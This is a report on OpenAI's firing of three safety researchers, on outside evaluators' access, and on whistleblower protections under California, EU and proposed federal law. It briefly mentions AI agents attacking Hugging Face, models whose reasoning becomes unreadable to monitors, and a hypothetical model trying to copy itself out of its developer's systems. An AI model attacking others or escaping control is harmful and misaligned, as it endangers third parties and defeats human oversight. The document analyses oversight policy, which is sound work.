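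Months before the attack, according to the *New York Times*, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman in which twenty House Democrats repeated this account and added that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August. If the account is accurate, executives heard an objection and overruled it, and the public found out only after the agents had attacked another company.

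In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could keep up. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a count of 1,386 signatures by Wang, who coined "pacing" in this sense. Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). METR's report had alarmed him, and he warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI. After Coxon left, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed the idea of pacing, and Altman made his September promise to outside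 evaluators. By then Altman had publicly taken up causes that Wang and Korbak had been working for.

### The leak inquiry

Balesni and Korbak had also spent months arguing that AI companies should keep their models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out their reasoning in a text called a chain of thought, and OpenAI's researchers read these texts to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Newer designs could do more of that reasoning in internal calculations that people can't read. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they had led a paper on the subject with co-authors from several rival companies.

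Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, is the fullest account of what happened next. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", but the company began an investigation to find the source.

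OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected the three of passing secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and according to Balesni, they also suspected Greenblatt of leaking to the press. On some of the phones, they found disappearing chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three deny ever sharing any outside the company.

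OpenAI had some reason to worry about protecting its secrets. Weeks before the dismissals, authorities had arrested a Saudi national who allegedly bugged sensitive discussions in its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which also gives the date of the dismissals. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported campaigners' reactions that same day.

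### Who received the letter

The three addressed their letter of 8 October to the SSC, which can halt a release; the SAG, which only advises; and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what the council does or who sits on it, and news reports name it without explaining it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that all three bodies held "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI", so at least these employees regarded the council as part of the company's safety system.

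It isn't clear that any of the recipients could do much about a dismissal. The SSC can demand reports from leadership, so it could presumably ask for the findings of the leak inquiry. Members of the SAG are in a weaker position, since leadership appoints them, and a member who acted on the letter would be challenging the people who had just fired three colleagues. The three asked the recipients to share the letter widely inside the company and to act on three recommendations, but they didn't ask for their jobs back.

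### What the researchers say they did

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He had messaged Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help read the agents' logs, on Signal as well as OpenAI's internal Slack. The letter defends Korbak on the grounds that nobody at OpenAI had run such an investigation before, that the company was developing its policies as it went along, and that he tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

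Balesni was trying to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. He wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He had shared a proposal on the subject with Greenblatt, but says he removed company secrets first and had OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and coordinated the work with board members and senior executives. If so, others at OpenAI should be able to confirm it, but none has done so publicly.

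Wang's case has little to do with Greenblatt. She says OpenAI told her that it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove the access, but the department failed to do so. Her phone displayed both inboxes together, and she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to see what Wang did wrong. OpenAI may have objected to how she used what she read, but she says she shared it with nobody.

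The letter also mentions a rumour that one or more of the three had shared a memo meant for the board. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them and that they believed the assumption behind it was mistaken.

### What OpenAI says

In an internal memo on 7 October, before the letter became public, an unnamed OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with its recommendations and denied that the company dismissed people for raising concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. Two days later, OpenAI's research leaders published a longer statement, which Financial Express quotes in full. They wrote that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They declined to give details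 because they generally keep employment matters private, but they praised the researchers' work and willingness to challenge ideas.

The company has since told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the *Journal* that it hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that using the app wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without describing the conduct.

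Some of the public evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy the company allowed him to say so. Balesni had written, while an OpenAI employee, that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone. OpenAI also didn't dismiss the several hundred other employees who had signed the petition. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI fired people merely for criticising it, but doesn't rule out that it dismissed the three because their criticism had begun to interfere with its plans.

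### What outsiders can't check

Nobody outside the dispute knows what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, what its policies said at the time, or what the investigators found on the phones. The company presumably has a file on this. The three say they never received a written explanation, so they can't publish the accusation and answer it. It isn't public whether the SSC has read the file.

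If the disappearing messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the two men can use them to prove whether Korbak or Balesni revealed a secret. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do protect people whose phones are stolen. But an employer investigating a leak will naturally find them suspicious, and a person who handles other people's secrets might want a record in case they are accused of leaking.

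In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that the official reasons are probably a pretext, because OpenAI gave each researcher a different and rather weak reason yet fired all three at the same hour. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single leak inquiry could find different offences by different people, and a company worried about secrets would want to stop the first person it dismissed from warning the others. The weakness of the reasons is better evidence, although it rests on the researchers' own accounts of what OpenAI told them.

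The people caught by the inquiry were advocates of outside oversight, but a fair inquiry would tend to catch them. They talked to outsiders more than most of their colleagues did, so they had more opportunities to break a rule about doing so.

The best test would be how OpenAI treated the other people it questioned. If several had used Signal to discuss their work with outsiders and OpenAI dismissed only those who had campaigned hardest, its explanation would look weak. If it dismissed all of them, the researchers' explanation would look much weaker. OpenAI could publish the numbers without naming anyone.

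OpenAI may also have sincerely but mistakenly believed it had found leakers, in which case the dismissals were neither retaliatory nor justified. Balesni has said that part of him hopes it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

### Three recommendations

OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, but its published answers were narrower than the requests.

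| What the researchers asked for | OpenAI's answer on 9 October | What OpenAI has done since |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Altman's promise of ongoing, employee-like access for outside evaluators, and don't use the dismissals as an excuse to retreat | It was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them | Announced four assessments in November, with access well short of an employee's |
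| Don't go ahead with developments that make frontier models harder to monitor | Preserving the ability to monitor models requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI | Doesn't appear to have announced such a commitment |
| Publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out how they may work with outside safety organisations | It encourages debate and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns; many of its researchers already work with outside organisations | Doesn't appear to have published general rules for staff |

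The difference is largest on monitoring. The letter asked OpenAI and its competitors to hold back from less readable designs for as long as they rely on reading the models' reasoning. It is much easier to agree that every company should do this than to do it. OpenAI could fully support an industry-wide commitment and still build such a model, on the grounds that its competitors hadn't yet signed anything. The competitive problem is real, since a company that holds back alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

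In a post quoted by thezvi, Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in their access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised far more, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI's statement didn't address the request for written rules. That request was probably the easiest to grant, and it bears most directly on whether the dismissals were fair.

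### When is talking to a reviewer a leak?

Suppose METR is trying to understand why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and asks its contact at OpenAI whether the model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down. Without an answer, METR can't tell how far to trust the reasoning in the logs. But the answer would reveal something about the model's design, which OpenAI guards closely. If the contact answers, a manager will think he either did his job or leaked a trade secret, depending on whether the manager cares more about a thorough investigation or about secrecy.

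People at OpenAI disagreed about METR's access. Korbak says he raised concerns internally that METR wouldn't get enough. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Both aims are reasonable, but an employee who has to answer METR's questions before the disagreement is settled is in a dangerous position.

OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear and the researchers' claim that the company was still writing them may both be true. OpenAI could have had a clear general rule against sending secrets over unapproved apps without having written down what staff could tell METR's investigators. Its case is stronger on the choice of app, because that issue doesn't depend on how unusual the investigation was. Its case is weaker on the content of the conversations if, as the three researchers say, managers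 knew about them and had encouraged them.

Greenblatt's several roles made it even harder to tell official communication from a breach. During the summer he worked for Redwood, helped METR with its investigation and campaigned for limits on less readable models. He then became a suspect in the leak. An employee who messaged him about the Hugging Face logs on official business could have committed a breach by messaging him about model designs the same afternoon. Employees would have had to keep track of which role he was asking in.

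OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises his account, in which the company had already admonished him for sending the board a memo about its poor security and was looking for a reason to fire him. This is only his side, but it shows that employees and the company disagreed about what counts as a leak more than two years before the Hugging Face investigation, so OpenAI had time to write a clearer rule.

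Anthropic has written such a rule. In October it gave METR's staff employee-like access and told its own employees to share information with them, except for categories it considered especially likely to leak, including model architectures. Under that rule, the contact in the example would know not to answer. Clear rules like this protect employees from unfair dismissal, but METR still wouldn't have its answer, and the exempt category is the one that worried Korbak and Balesni most.

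### Why colleagues might go quiet

A dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking frankly even if the company had a good reason for it, because they have to act on what they can see. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that OpenAI is telling the truth about the dismissals, and that if it isn't, each frank answer she gives an auditor carries a 5% risk of losing her job. If she gives 20 such answers during a project, she faces an overall risk of dismissal of about 13%, which is a strong reason to be vague even though she mostly believes the company.

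OpenAI's refusal to give details adds to the problem. If employees knew that the offence was, say, sending a design document to a friend, they could avoid doing that and carry on talking to auditors. Since they don't know, their safest course is to avoid anything that resembles what the three did. OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but this won't reassure many employees when the three it dismissed also say they acted in good faith.

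OpenAI wants to discourage some behaviour. If the three did leak designs, their colleagues are right to become more careful with designs. The harm comes when employees also stop doing things the company permits, such as telling an approved assessor that a test is badly designed.

So far, the evidence that this has happened is weak. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns, and Wang fears that staff won't tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have a stake in the dispute, and their statements are based on what other people told them or what they expect to happen. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff hadn't commented on the dismissals. They may be afraid, but they may also lack the facts or prefer not to discuss former colleagues in public.

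A comparison of behaviour before and after 1 October would provide better evidence. OpenAI could count how many concerns staff raise, how often they contact outside safety groups, and how many refuse interviews with assessors. The totals alone would mislead, because the new assessment programme will increase contact with outsiders whether or not people are afraid. A better method would compare employees who worked with outside groups before October with those who never did, much like the study of newcomers and veterans at the Federal Reserve. The first group has more reason to feel threatened, so its behaviour should change more if fear is the cause. An anonymous survey would also help, particularly if OpenAI had asked the same questions before the dismissals.

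### What has followed

Only OpenAI's management, whose decision the researchers were disputing, has replied to the letter. The SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council don't appear to have commented on it publicly. Christiano, who had joined the SSC less than a month before the dismissals, doesn't appear to have replied either. The SSC may have looked into the matter privately.

The House Democrats' letter to Altman, led by Greg Casar of Texas and dated 29 October, contained 11 sets of questions. The lawmakers asked what information the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, or anyone who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers and urged it to keep its pause on training and testing its most capable models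 until independent oversight was in place. They requested a reply by 13 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one, and individual members of Congress can't compel a reply by letter.

California's lawsuit, filed three days after that deadline, is about the Hugging Face attack rather than the dismissals. In a statement quoted in L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work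 after the attack. The case could reveal more about the two employees who warned executives before the attack, since their warnings bear on whether OpenAI should have foreseen it.

It is less likely to reveal why OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A lawsuit by the three could force the company to produce its inquiry's findings and the policies it says they broke, but none of them appears to have announced one.

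## What whistleblower law protects, and whom

An employee who loses her job after opposing a release can win a retaliation case only if she reported a kind of problem that the law covers, to somebody the law names. Proving that the model was dangerous isn't enough. Legislators wrote most whistleblower laws with fraud, pollution and other illegal conduct in mind, but a company can often release a model against its advisers' recommendation without breaking any law.

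### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. In late January, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI.

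The law gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a deadly loss of control over a model and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A member of OpenAI's SAG would almost certainly qualify. An information security engineer might, but a court may have to decide.

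A covered employee may report two kinds of problem, and needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the problem exists. The first is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

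The second kind of problem is a breach of SB 53 itself. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking the framework is illegal. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework. Any employee, covered or not, may report such a breach under California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct in every industry.

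Covered employees may take either problem to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix it. The list doesn't include journalists, the public or outside safety organisations such as METR. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been talking to METR. LawAI points out that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

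### A way to reach the directors

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report these problems inside the company. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. It doesn't have to share a report with any officer or director the report accuses.

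This partly fills the gap in OpenAI's rules for the SAG, which don't guarantee that directors hear about a split or an overruled recommendation. A member who uses the channel can get her objection to the board without a director asking for it. But the directors may not see it for three months, and the company may have released the model by then. Anonymity also gives little protection in a small group, since the chair will probably recognise an argument that one member made at the last meeting.

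SB 53 lets an employee use the reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but it protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, have her identity exposed, and have no claim under SB 53.

An employee who qualifies has a fairly strong case. If a SAG member writes to the Attorney General in March and OpenAI dismisses her in April, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a more demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief before the case is decided, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence. If she wins, the court can order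 OpenAI to pay her legal fees.

The state's own penalty should worry a company much less than the threat of a lawsuit. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is at most 0.002% of the revenue of any company that counts as a large developer.

### When nobody has broken the law

OpenAI's framework lets leadership overrule the SAG, so doing so doesn't breach it. A member who objects to the decision must usually rely on the catastrophic-risk provision instead, which doesn't require her colleagues to agree with her. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that a model will escape and cause a disaster, and leadership thinks the chance is 0.1%, she may still have reasonable cause to believe the danger is substantial.

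But many serious objections fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In the invented case of the model that is very good at finding security flaws, five SAG members' main objection was that criminals would use it. The definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack directed by a criminal wouldn't count, however large it was.

The well-being council's objections to adult mode wouldn't qualify either. Emotional dependence on a chatbot isn't one of the three listed causes of harm. Even if it were, 60 suicides after separate conversations probably wouldn't count as a "single incident".

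A misleading statement is easier to report. If OpenAI announced that its safety advisers had approved a release they had opposed, any employee could report the announcement to the Attorney General as a suspected breach. The company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But if OpenAI said only that it had considered the risks and found them acceptable, the statement would probably be true.

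Lawmakers had reasons to keep the protection narrow. If every disagreement about risk were a protected disclosure, a company might be unable to dismiss a safety researcher who passed trade secrets to an official whenever she was overruled. Still, the 50-casualty threshold seems much too high for that purpose. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers danger to even one person and protects contractors as well as employees.

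### What the European Union adds

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers far more people than SB 53. It protects anyone who learns of a breach through their work, including contractors, volunteers, former staff, job applicants and non-executive directors. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation. LawAI considers their exclusion from SB 53 a significant omission because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

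The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in late July, doesn't appear to have changed that date. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so companies can't breach those duties before then. The duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which matter most for safety advisers, have applied since August 2025.

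Whistleblowers may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously to submit reports in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office.

Article 15 of the directive also protects some disclosures to the public, including through the press. A whistleblower may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or has little prospect of success, for instance because officials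 are colluding with the company.

The exception for irreversible damage could matter for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once thousands of people have copied such a model, the company can't withdraw it the way it could withdraw a chatbot hosted on its own servers. An employee who learns that her company will unlawfully publish an open-weight model in two days has a good argument for calling a newspaper before the release.

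The directive still requires a breach, but its definition includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, rights or society. An adviser could argue that releasing a model despite an unanswered warning breaches that duty. The company would reply that it had assessed the risk and reached a different conclusion, so she might lose, but she would have a stronger case than under SB 53.

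The directive's protection depends on where an employee works, because it applies through the national laws of EU member states. An OpenAI employee in Dublin therefore has a much clearer claim than one in San Francisco. The employee in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool, but an Irish court couldn't easily get her job back.

### The federal bill

Congress has been considering a broader national rule. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the Senate with senators from both parties, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties.

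That standard would suit overruled advisers better than California's. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill counts a company's failure to respond appropriately to such a danger as a violation. A SAG member could argue that releasing a model against the group's advice was such a failure. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the Hugging Face attack as an example. An employee who had foreseen it and warned a government body might have had no protection under existing law, because the danger she reported may not have been illegal. SB 53 would have helped her only if she reasonably expected a much larger disaster than the one that occurred, or suspected that OpenAI was breaking the new rules.

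Under the bill, a whistleblower could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue in federal court if the department didn't act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies couldn't make employees sign these rights away, according to a summary on congress.wiki. Legal 500 reports that the bill covers former employees and independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues say the extension to contractors came in a later version, which Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

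None of this is law yet. Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent, and it was still pending in early November. Congress hadn't finished the defence bill by 17 November either, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and the amendment's fate is uncertain. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

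Another federal proposal could weaken California's law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft that would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. The office of one of its sponsors said that federal rules would replace California's frontier safety law, SB 53. If developers then had no state-law duty to follow their published frameworks, employees could no longer report breaches of that duty, the most useful violation they can report now, even if SB 53's ban on retaliation survived. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, so the effect would depend on the final text.

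### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic's staff gained another form of protection when the company went public in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress about suspected fraud on investors. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the act can also protect employees of a listed company's private contractors.

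Securities whistleblower law helps a safety adviser when the company has misled its investors. Suppose Anthropic tells shareholders that it completes certain safety tests before every release, and an employee discovers that it skipped them for its most profitable model. She can report this as suspected securities fraud if the omission would matter to investors. If Anthropic instead ran the tests and its leadership accepted a risk that she would have rejected, there may be nothing false to report.

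This law doesn't protect leaks to the media either, even about suspected fraud. A federal appeals court whose rulings also apply in California held this in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), which concerned the dismissal of two Boeing auditors who had given information to a Seattle newspaper.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for whistleblowers, who receive between 10% and 30% of the money the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The act also gives employees double back pay if their employer retaliates, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that they must have reported to the SEC first. These rules can cover private companies such as OpenAI, since they too can defraud investors.

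### Four people object to the same release

The table shows whether California's whistleblower laws would protect four people from retaliation in a hypothetical case. OpenAI's advisers recommend against releasing a model because it tried to copy itself out of the company's systems during tests, but leadership releases it anyway. Four people want to object: a SAG member, a member of an outside council, a contracted evaluator and a former employee who ran some of the tests. All four have good reason to fear an incident causing over $1 billion in damage.

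| Who objects | To the board | To a regulator | To a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG member | Probably | Yes, to the Attorney General or a federal authority | No |
| Outside council member | No | No | No |
| Contracted evaluator | No, unless a court treats them as an OpenAI employee | No, with the same exception | No |
| Former employee | Unclear | Unclear | No |

The SAG member is the best protected. Directors probably count as people with authority over her, and she can also reach them through the anonymous channel. The law is less certain to help if OpenAI punishes her by not reappointing her to the SAG, since she would keep her job and salary.

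The council member has no protection because SB 53 applies to employees. He may not need much, as OpenAI can't dismiss him from his university job. The company can stop inviting him to meetings, though, and it may be able to sue him if he breaks a confidentiality agreement.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections late in the legislative process, one of several changes made to satisfy opponents. The evaluator is therefore not covered. A few months earlier, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study on which the bill drew, had recommended legal protection for outside evaluators as well as whistleblowers. Evaluators often see the same test results as the SAG, so leaving them out is hard to justify.

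SB 53 doesn't mention former employees. It forbids a developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting to the authorities, which should invalidate an exit agreement that tried to do so. But OpenAI can still hurt a former employee in other ways, such as excluding her from a share sale, and the text doesn't clearly prohibit that.

A separate federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, gives all four some protection. It shields them from liability under trade-secret law if they confidentially give a trade secret to a government official solely to report a suspected breach of law. It doesn't protect their jobs or contracts, and it doesn't cover reports of a danger that nobody suspects is illegal.

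The results would be different if all four worked in the EU and reasonably believed the release breached the AI Act. The directive would protect the SAG member, the evaluator and the former employee when they reported to the company or a regulator. It would probably protect the council member too, since it covers volunteers and the self-employed. All of them could go to a newspaper if they met the conditions in Article 15.

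### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

People considering reporting their employer need to know what is likely to happen to them as well as what legal protections they have. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. The study used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 details about each case, such as whom the person told first and what happened to their career. Many results are ranges because the sources didn't always settle the answer.

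Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of them, and at least 13% received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half, although it helped 17–30%. At least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it to somebody outside. California's law protects external reports only if they go to a public authority, so an employee has no further protected step if state and federal authorities both ignore the report.

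The sample has serious limits, which the study acknowledges. It includes only people whose reports succeeded and became well known, so it can't show how many others gave up or how their employers treated them. Only 13% sought anonymity, but this share may be low because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. Even if the 30 cases had been drawn at random, the retaliation figure would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Most of the cases also involved clear wrongdoing, such as fraud, and an adviser who disputes a judgement about risk may find it harder to win support.

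Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office that would accept anonymous tips, protect whistleblowers from retaliation and pay them a share of any fine. They suggest paying more than the SEC's 10–30%, because people who work at AI companies may be giving up very lucrative careers. Rewards large enough to make up for that would require much larger fines than SB 53 allows. Its maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $1.7 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. An adviser whose company hadn't broken a rule would get no reward, since there would be no fine to share.

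The office would need enough staff to read the tips it received. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say its whistleblower programme has only 30 to 50 employees. If the lower figure is right, each employee would have to handle more than 800 tips a year.

The study recommends a service that helps people work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken the law. For overruled advisers, this may be its most useful recommendation, as well as its cheapest. Before risking her job, an employee could find out that her objection falls outside SB 53, or that a misleading sentence in the company's safety report brings it within the law.

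### Has anyone used the new laws?

No court appears to have ruled on a retaliation claim under SB 53, and nobody seems to have said publicly that they reported under it. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published figures for its reporting tool. People may still have used either channel. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, so a SAG member could have written to the Attorney General without the public knowing.

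Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed. The summary will combine the reports and remove names, and it must leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or a whistleblower's identity. If only one or two people file reports in the first year, the summary may contain very little.
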